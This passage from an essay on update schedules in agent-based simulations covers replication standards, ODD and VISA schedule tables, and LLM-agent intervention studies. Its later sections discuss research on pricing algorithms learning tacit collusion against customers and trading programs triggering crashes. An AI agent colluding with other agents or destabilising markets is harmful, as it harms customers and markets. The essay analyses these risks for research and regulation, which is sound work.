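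Wilensky and Rand credit the same 1996 study with three standards for a successful match. *Numerical identity* means that both programs produce exactly the same numbers. *Distributional equivalence* means that their results are statistically indistinguishable over many runs. *Relational alignment* means only that both programs' results change in the same direction when an input changes. The last standard can easily miss a schedule effect. The two culture models met it even before the correction, since Axelrod's main finding held in both.

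A replication's independence matters as much as the choice of standard. Wilensky and Rand recommend finishing a first version before contacting the original modellers, and warn that looking at their code too early can lead to unconscious copying. Using different software also helps, so that the two programs don't share a default order.

### Recording the schedule

Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if published descriptions gave the full schedule. The most widely used standard for describing agent-based models is ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details). *The ODD Protocol for Describing Agent-Based and Other Simulation Models* (Grimm, Railsback and colleagues, 2020) sets out its seven elements. The third, "Process overview and scheduling", covers which agents do what, in what order, and when their states change.

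In *ODD Guidance and Checklists* (2020), a supplement to that paper, lead authors Steve Railsback and Daniel Ayllón recommend writing this entry as a list of actions. For any variable that agents share, it should also specify whether the value changes after each agent or only after all of them have acted. An entry for the random-order version of the lake might read:

```
1. The fish stock regrows by a random amount.
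2. Each boat reads the stock, then fishes or stays in port.
     Order: reshuffled every generation.
     Stock: changes after each boat (asynchronous updating).
Reason: boats leave port at no fixed time and can see the current stock.
```

To judge whether a schedule is incidental, readers most need the modeller's reason for choosing it, which ODD recommends but doesn't require. Railsback and Ayllón list three common reasons for an order: the agents don't interact, so any order will do; a random order avoids artifacts; or the order represents a hierarchy. However, a random order can still produce artifacts. Shuffling prevents the same agents from always going first, but giving every agent exactly one turn per pass can itself change the result, as it may have done in Axtell's model of firms.

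Grimm and colleagues acknowledge that some descriptions written to the ODD standard still lack the detail needed to rebuild the model, partly because authors describe the model they have in mind and not the program. They propose the motto "Describe what the program does, not what you think the model does".

*VISA* (Zhou He, July 2026) leaves less room for interpretation because it replaces the written description with eight linked tables. One table is a schedule that gives each process a step number, an acting agent, a condition and one of four execution modes.

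| VISA mode | How agents act | Equivalent scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | All respond to the state at the start of the step | Synchronous |
| Sequential | One at a time, in a set order | Fixed order |
| Random-order | One at a time, in a new order each step | Random order |
| Asynchronous | At independently drawn times, or in response to events | Event-driven, for example with random clocks |

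The modeller adds details in brackets, such as "Sequential (by wealth, descending)" or "Asynchronous (Poisson, λ)". VISA uses "asynchronous" more narrowly than most of the literature, which applies the word to the last three modes. VISA has no separate mode for partial synchrony, though a modeller could probably record it as synchronous with a random condition.

VISA also has 19 consistency rules that software can check. One requires every process to appear in the schedule, and another requires processes with the same step number to share a mode. These rules can catch a process that the modeller forgot to schedule, but they can't detect a wrongly recorded mode, because they compare the tables with one another, not with the original code. The schedule table also has no column for the reason for a mode, so ODD's rationale is still worth adding.

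Zhou He tested VISA on three models by other people and rebuilt two of them in Python; the originals were in NetLogo. The aim was to reproduce qualitative patterns. In both versions of one model, wolves evolved shorter strides when moving used energy and longer ones when it didn't. Matching patterns in this way is relational alignment, so moderate differences due to scheduling could have gone unnoticed. There is no evidence yet on whether people rebuild models more accurately from VISA than from ODD.

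Another supplement to the 2020 ODD paper recommends describing simulation experiments as scientists describe laboratory ones. For a schedule test, that means reporting every updating scheme tried, the number of turns per agent, the number of runs, and all comparisons, including those that showed no difference.

### Interventions on LLM agents

With LLM agents, even the strategy rule is uncertain, because it is a sentence that the language model has to interpret. *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes a way to test whether such a rule produces a collective outcome. Researchers first check that the simulated world works and that the outcome has room to rise or fall. They then write the suspected mechanism as a sentence, predict its effect, and run the world with and without that sentence in every agent's profile,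 keeping everything else the same. Finally, they read the record of the agents' actions to see whether the proposed process took place.

One study repeated the comparison across many *configurations*, each combining a language model with particular wordings of the rule, the profiles and the world. Its largest test used a game in which four players decide how much to contribute to a shared project. The test covered 268 configurations, with four language models and five rules, each rule in 26 wordings.

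Some rules had a stable effect. When players were told to take the option that left them the most credits, the share of decisions in which they contributed fell by 79 percentage points, from about 85%, and it fell under every wording. The effects of other rules depended on their wording or position. Half the wordings of a rule about disliking unequal earnings moved contributions in the opposite direction from the prediction. A rule about matching others' expected contributions raised the share by 12 points at the end of the profile, but by only about 4 near the beginning.

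Liu and colleagues also drew smaller samples from their data to see how many configurations it takes to reach a reliable conclusion. Samples of eight always identified the rule with the strongest effect relative to its variation. But samples of 40 reproduced the full study's conclusions about all five rules only 80% of the time, mainly because one effect was close to zero. The same difficulty arises when testing schedules, because detecting a large effect takes far fewer runs than showing that an effect is close to zero.

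In another game, where players changed groups after every round, a rule telling them to do what those around them had been doing raised contributions by 1.76 credits. The record shows that the increase was already there in the first round, before anyone had seen what others gave, so imitation could not have started it. A modeller can apply the same check to schedules. If two schedules give different results before any agent could have responded to another, the cause is probably a coding error or a different starting state.

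Liu and colleagues kept the order of interaction the same within every comparison, so their work does not test schedules. They did vary a related setting, the number of actions an agent can take in each period. In a simulated neighbourhood, households with no limit on actions decided to move in only one of six trial runs, while households limited to one action per period did so in all six. How much an agent can do in a turn may therefore determine whether the behaviour under study occurs.

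Their method would extend to schedules if researchers made the schedule part of the configuration and measured a rule's effect under each one. Suppose that in the invented lake, a new fishing rule cuts the collapse rate from 62% to 42% under synchronous updating, and from 33% to 13% under random sequential updating. The rule prevents 20 collapses per 100 runs under both schedules, although the collapse rate itself depends on the schedule. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rule helps under either schedule, but their prediction of how often lakes collapse would depend on which one they used.

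### What the tests can't rule out

No finite set of runs can cover every schedule. Ten agents can take turns in 3,628,800 different fixed orders, and there are about 102 million ways to divide them into groups that update one after another. These counts exclude orders that change from pass to pass, unequal rates and delays. One schedule that changes the result proves that the result depends on the schedule. If every schedule tried gives the same result, the modeller has shown robustness only for those schedules, unless there is also a proof like the one for products that nobody gives up.

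Schedules can also agree for reasons other than robustness. The outcome may have been unable to vary, as in some of the comparisons between the two culture models. Or the schedules may share another assumption that produces the result, as when Baiardi and colleagues' first two schedules both let each drone finish its control loop without interruption.

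## How far does schedule sensitivity weaken simulated evidence of harm among AI agents?

Suppose a researcher simulates a group of AI agents and finds that they do something harmful, such as keeping prices high at customers' expense. A second researcher reruns the simulation under another schedule, and the harm disappears. A sceptic could then argue as follows:

1. Whether the harm occurs in the simulation depends on the schedule.
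2. The modeller chose the schedule for convenience.
3. Deployed agents act at different speeds, and their speeds change.
4. So the simulation gives little reason to expect the harm among deployed agents.

Huberman and Glance raised much the same objection to the spatial prisoner's dilemma, where the simulated result was cooperation rather than a harm. All three premises are at least partly true in the cases researchers have studied. But people use simulations to support several kinds of claim, and the argument is much stronger against some than others.

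*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report by Hammond and colleagues, names several harms that the argument might apply to. One is collusion, which the report defines as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. Another is destabilising dynamics, in which agents' reactions to one another become self-reinforcing, as in the 2010 stock market "flash crash". Collusion is the better test case, because researchers have varied the schedule in a simulation of it.

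### Pricing programs on separate clocks

In earlier simulations of collusion, pricing programs updated either all at once or in strict turns. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, instead gave each of two competing Q-learning programs its own random clock. Whenever one program updates its price, the other updates too with probability q, so they never update together at q = 0 and always do at q = 1. The researchers measured collusion on a scale where 0 is competitive profits and 1 is monopoly profits.

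They tested programs with three levels of information about the rival.

| What each program knows | Always together (q = 1) | Separate clocks (q = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the rival | High prices, if the programs seldom experiment | Roughly competitive prices |
| The rival's average price since its own last update | High prices, with punishment of price cuts | Little more collusion than between programs that choose at random, and hardly any punishment |
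| The rival's current price | High prices, with punishment | Prices still high, with punishment |

Programs that have no information about each other can reach high prices only by switching at the same time. In the simplest case, there is one high price and one low one, and each program revises only its profit estimate for the price it has just charged. When both charge the low price, profits are poor, so both programs' estimates for that price fall until they are below their estimates for the high price. If the programs update together, both then switch to the high price, earn more and stay there for a while. If they update separately, the first to switch earns little because its rival is still charging the low price. Wardil and da Silva's agents could likewise escape mutual defection only if both switched in the same step.

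Conjeaud and colleagues checked this explanation by changing the schedule partway through a run. For 100,000 updates, two programs on a common clock alternated between high and low prices. After the researchers separated the clocks, the programs did not return to joint high prices and ended up charging the low price most of the time.

The sceptic's claim that the harm depends on the schedule is therefore true of two kinds of program and largely false of the third. A researcher who used only simultaneous updating could not have discovered this, because the two informed kinds of program behave differently only when competing programs update at different times. When competitors always update together, the rival's average price since the last update is the same as its current price, so the two informed kinds are identical.

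Separate clocks also make the average less informative, because it may combine several of the rival's prices. This loss of information probably explains much of the fall in collusion among programs that see only the average, since programs that see the current price keep colluding.

For the informed programs, the researchers kept the average number of updates the same at every q, which makes the comparison fair, but they ran only ten simulations at each value. Because both programs update at the same average rate, the study doesn't show what happens when one seller reprices hourly and the other weekly, as some of Brown and MacKay's retailers did.

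### Is the schedule one of the rules?

Saying that a modeller chose a schedule for convenience suggests that it is a detail of the program and not part of the theory. One way to think about this is through the philosopher Mark Bedau's account of *weak emergence*. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, he calls a large-scale pattern weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale facts but can be derived from them only by simulation. One of his examples is a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life that changes wildly for 1,103 steps and then stops growing, which we can find out only by running it.

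Bedau's small-scale facts include the state of every part, the rule by which the parts change, and any chance events. In his statement of the Game of Life, a cell's next state depends on how many of its neighbours were alive "at the previous moment", so synchronous updating is part of the rule. Without some schedule, no later state could be derived. When a scheme draws agents at random, the scheme is part of the rule and the order it produces is a chance event.

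On this account, a modeller who switches from synchronous to asynchronous updating is studying a different system. Bedau illustrates how much a small rule change can matter with a version of the Game of Life in which live cells need exactly three live neighbours to survive, instead of two or three. Every starting pattern he considers quickly shrinks to a few small remnants that are either stable or blinking.

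A harm that appears in a synchronous simulation is a real consequence of its rules, but those rules include all agents updating at the same time. The result carries over to deployed agents if their timing is similar or if the harm doesn't depend on timing. This supports the sceptic's demand for a realistic schedule, but a schedule chosen for convenience can still be realistic. Conjeaud and colleagues note that repeated auctions are naturally synchronous, so simultaneous updating chosen out of habit would suit a model of an auction, though probably not one of a shop.

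Not every modeller in this field chose an updating schedule for convenience. Klein gave a reason for making pricing programs take turns, and Calvano and colleagues gave one for not doing so.

Bedau also distinguishes patterns that depend on particular chance events from those that would have occurred anyway. If a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone is late, whichever cars are in front. A modeller can test for this robustness by changing the random seed. A harm that also persists under a different update scheme has passed a harder test, because the model's rules have changed as well as the chance events.

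### How do deployed agents keep time?

The best public timing data from 2026 come from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents are supposed to post. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that activates an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more. If all the agents were activated at the same time, synchronous rounds would be a fair model of the site.

*Fast Response or Silence* (Eziz, 2026) tested whether AI agents shared a four-hour rhythm and found almost no sign of one. Their activity scored 0.03 on a scale from 0, when activity is spread evenly across the cycle, to 1, when it all falls at the same point. Only about a tenth of comments received a reply, but half of those replies arrived within 4.6 seconds and 90% within 50 seconds. The time by which 90% had arrived ranged from 25 seconds in casual social forums to 48 minutes in forums about philosophy.

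The gaps between an agent's posts also vary widely. For 9,838 agents, Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, divided the standard deviation of these gaps by their average. This ratio would be 0 for a perfect timer and 1 for a random clock with exponential waits. The median was 1.08, and only 15% of agents were below 0.5. Li takes irregular timing as a sign that a person was prompting the agent, but a random clock would also produce a ratio close to the median. Whatever the cause, a random clock is a better first approximation to the typical agent than a fixed interval. It would still be a poor model of the 17% of agents with ratios above 2, whose posts came in much stronger bursts.

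An average rate can hide such bursts. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes one agent that wrote 6,224 comments in eleven days. It averaged one comment every two and a half minutes, but 48% of the gaps between comments were shorter than five seconds.

Speeds change over time too. Li found that four accounts produced about 32% of all comments until the platform intervened, when their share fell to 0.5%. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers set their own Moltbook agents to wake every 20 minutes. Each agent completed about 400 of the 504 sessions scheduled in a week. The researchers restarted failed sessions by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

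The premise about speed is therefore well supported, at least for Moltbook. But agents with different speeds can still act at the same time. An agent that replies within five seconds may be reacting to an event or working through a batch, and is probably not waiting for a four-hour timer. Eziz notes that batched execution could produce some of the patterns in the data.

Conjeaud and colleagues describe three ways in which pricing programs could update together without an agreement to do so. One program may monitor its rival's website and reprice whenever the rival does, a surge in demand may prompt both to reprice, or a platform may set when price changes take effect. Hammond and colleagues raise a similar possibility for financial markets, where agents with similar strategies may all sell at once because they respond to the same signal. They warn that this could become worse if a few AI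 models make decisions for very many agents.

### Can it happen, why, and how often?

A simulation may support the claim that a harm is possible, that a particular mechanism produces it, or that it will occur at some rate. Schedule sensitivity affects these claims very differently.

A single example is enough to show that a harm is possible, provided real agents could face the same conditions. The simulations show that pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without being instructed to. That example still holds if the programs don't keep prices high under a different schedule. To refute the claim, a sceptic would have to show that no real market has the timing that produces the high prices, and auctions make that implausible.

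A change of schedule can weaken or strengthen claims about mechanisms. Economists disagree about why Q-learning programs charge high prices. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious*, maintain that programs that experiment at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. *Less than meets the eye* (2024) argues that the high prices and apparent punishments arise because the programs experiment simultaneously and are slow to change what they have learned, and that the prices and punishments do not cause each other.

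Having the programs update at different times helps distinguish these explanations. High prices then vanish among programs with no information about their rival, so those prices depended on simultaneous changes. But high prices and punishment both persist among programs that see the current price, so simultaneous updating can't be the whole explanation. This doesn't settle the dispute, because both programs in these runs still did most of their experimenting during the same early period.

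The sceptical argument is strongest against claims about rates. In an invented example, a simulation finds collusion in 80% of markets with a common clock and 5% of markets with separate clocks. If a tenth of real markets have a common clock, the predicted overall rate is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 5%, or 12.5%. If half do, it is 42.5%. More runs would make the 80% and 5% estimates more precise, but the share of markets with a common clock can only come from data on real markets. Even with that data, the forecast assumes that the rest of the model is right.

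Field data can sometimes avoid this problem. Hammond and colleagues report that in the German petrol study, profit margins rose by 28% where two competing stations both adopted pricing algorithms. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) adds that prices didn't change where a station had no local competitor. These figures measure the size of the effect without any assumption about schedules. They are weaker evidence about the mechanism, which may not have been collusion.

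### Selling faster than buyers can react

The three kinds of claim differ in the same way for market crashes. On 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Hammond and colleagues report that later studies found high-speed trading programs contributed to the crash but did not cause it. They expect more instability of this kind as more fast-moving agents enter such systems.

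In an invented example, fifty trading programs each hold one share, and the price has just fallen from 100 to 99. One program sells if the price is 99 or lower, another if it is 98 or lower, and so on down to 50. Each sale lowers the price by 1. If nobody buys, all fifty eventually sell under every schedule, for the same reason that the schedule didn't matter for a product that nobody gives up.

The model can also include human buyers, who raise the price by 1 every ten seconds until it is back at 100. If each program checks the price every tenth of a second, all fifty have sold within five seconds, before the first buyer acts. If each checks once a minute, starting at a random time, there is a five in six chance that the buyers restore the price before any program sells.

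At both speeds, each sale can trigger the next, but how often this leads to a crash depends on how fast the programs are compared with the buyers. A simulation that left out the buyers, or updated them at the same rate as the programs, could show that a chain of sales is possible but not how often one would occur.

### When the timing is the finding

If the outcome depends on timing that someone can measure or set, that dependence may be the study's most useful result. Conjeaud and colleagues suggest that adding random noise to pricing programs' update times could reduce collusion. They also suggest that platforms should show sellers their rivals' average prices over a period instead of current prices. Hammond and colleagues write that, for the most important systems, regulators might need to synchronise or desynchronise model updates, or limit how often the models learn.

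Governments already set schedules in some markets. Since 2001, Western Australia's FuelWatch scheme has required petrol stations to change their prices simultaneously, once a day. Conjeaud and colleagues say the academic consensus points to higher prices and tacit collusion under the scheme. Germany also made petrol prices more transparent, but didn't make stations change them together, and competition increased. This contrast fits the simulations, in which collusion is most likely when programs update together and can see each other's prices. But the comparison doesn't test the simulations, because the two places differ in many other ways and FuelWatch began long before learning algorithms were common.

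Since April 2026, Germany has had a schedule of its own, under which petrol stations may raise prices only once a day, at midday, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*. A July report from the federal cartel office, *Weitergabe der Energiesteuersenkung* (2026), found markedly fewer price swings. Prices did not fall as supporters had hoped, according to ntv's *Wird die 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen wieder abgeschafft?* (2026).

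The new rule synchronises price rises but not price cuts, a schedule that Conjeaud and colleagues did not simulate. The cartel office's report also covers a cut in fuel tax, which makes it harder to compare prices before and after the rule. Still, the rule shows that a legislature can choose an update scheme, and a simulation of the rule's effects would have to include that scheme.

### Harmless results need the same test

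The sceptical argument applies equally to simulations that find no harm. Suppose a company tests pricing programs that receive only a rival's average price, runs them on separate clocks, and finds little collusion. If it then sells them for use on a platform that applies everyone's price changes at the same moment, it has learned very little from the test about what will happen there.

Synchronous tests can also miss harm. In the trading example, if all fifty programs check the price at the same moment once a minute, at most one sells, and the buyers restore the price well before the next check. A modeller who used one-minute rounds would conclude that the market was stable, although programs that check every tenth of a second would crash it.

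In a more realistic case, Brown and MacKay attribute a price increase of roughly 5% to differences in pricing technology among five retailers. A model in which the retailers set prices simultaneously would miss this increase. In their fitted model, mergers also raise prices more than they would under simultaneous pricing, so a competition authority that relied on the simultaneous model could approve a merger that does more harm than the model predicted.

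When the real timing is unknown, schedule sensitivity is a reason for less confidence in forecasts of both harm and safety. A sceptic who rejects a simulated harm because of its schedule therefore can't treat a harmless run under another convenient schedule as evidence of safety.

### Does agreement across schedules count as evidence?

If the harm appears under every schedule a researcher tries, it may seem more likely to occur in reality. The biologist Richard Levins defended this reasoning in 1966, arguing that if models with different simplifying assumptions lead to similar results, the result depends relatively little on the details of any one model. The philosopher Michael Weisberg later developed the idea, known as *robustness analysis*. The researcher identifies the structure that the agreeing models share and concludes that this structure, not the assumptions that vary, tends to produce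 the result.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that comparing models adds no data about the world. If we knew that one of the models was true and all of them predicted the harm, we could expect it to occur. But we seldom know that one of them is true, and models can agree even if they are all false.

Their objection is weaker for schedules than for most other assumptions, because deployed agents must follow some schedule, and a proof that covers all schedules also covers the one they follow. Most studies have no such proof and test only a few schedules, which may be too similar to reveal a threshold like the one Saif and Gade found for cooperation.

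Even a proof that covers every schedule doesn't test the model's other assumptions. In Grujić and colleagues' grid experiment, people did not appear to copy their best-scoring neighbour, so a result that held for imitating agents under every schedule could still be wrong about people. Likewise, a result from simulated AI agents could be wrong about deployed agents if the simulated ones learn by a method that deployed agents don't use.

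Agreement between synchronous and asynchronous simulations can nevertheless make existing evidence more useful. *Derivational robustness and indirect confirmation* argues that agreement between models can strengthen the connection between their core assumptions and their shared result, by showing that auxiliary assumptions are not responsible. Suppose investigators found that two real pricing programs see each other's current prices and learn much as the simulated ones do. If researchers had simulated only synchronous updating, the investigators' finding would support a prediction of collusion only in markets where programs update synchronously. Since Conjeaud and colleagues found that such programs also collude when they update asynchronously, the finding supports the prediction in both kinds of market.

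### The records that would settle it

To forecast how often pricing programs will collude, researchers would need the following records from real markets:

- when each program checked its rivals' prices, including the times it left its own price unchanged
- when each price change took effect, and when rivals could see it
- what triggered the change, such as a timer, a rival's move, a shift in demand or a person
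- whether the program saw current prices or averages.

With the exact times of price changes, researchers could estimate how often rivals update together. Suppose two sellers each change a price 24 times a day at independent, random moments. Each change by one seller has about a 3% chance of falling within a minute of a change by the other, because the other's 24 two-minute windows cover 48 of the day's 1,440 minutes. If the records showed 30%, something would be causing the changes to coincide, and a simulation in which sellers update independently would be the wrong one to use.

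Existing data fall short of this. Brown and MacKay recorded prices hourly, which is enough to separate daily from weekly pricing but not to show whether two fast retailers changed a price in the same minute. Moltbook's public archive records posts and comments but not the times when an agent woke up, read the site and did nothing. Its comments also have a gap of almost 42 hours, and a social network is a poor guide to the timing of trades or prices. The German cartel office may have data closer to what is needed, at least for petrol. Radio Hamburg reports that the office has registered many deviations from the midday rule, and detecting them requires a record of when stations raise their prices.
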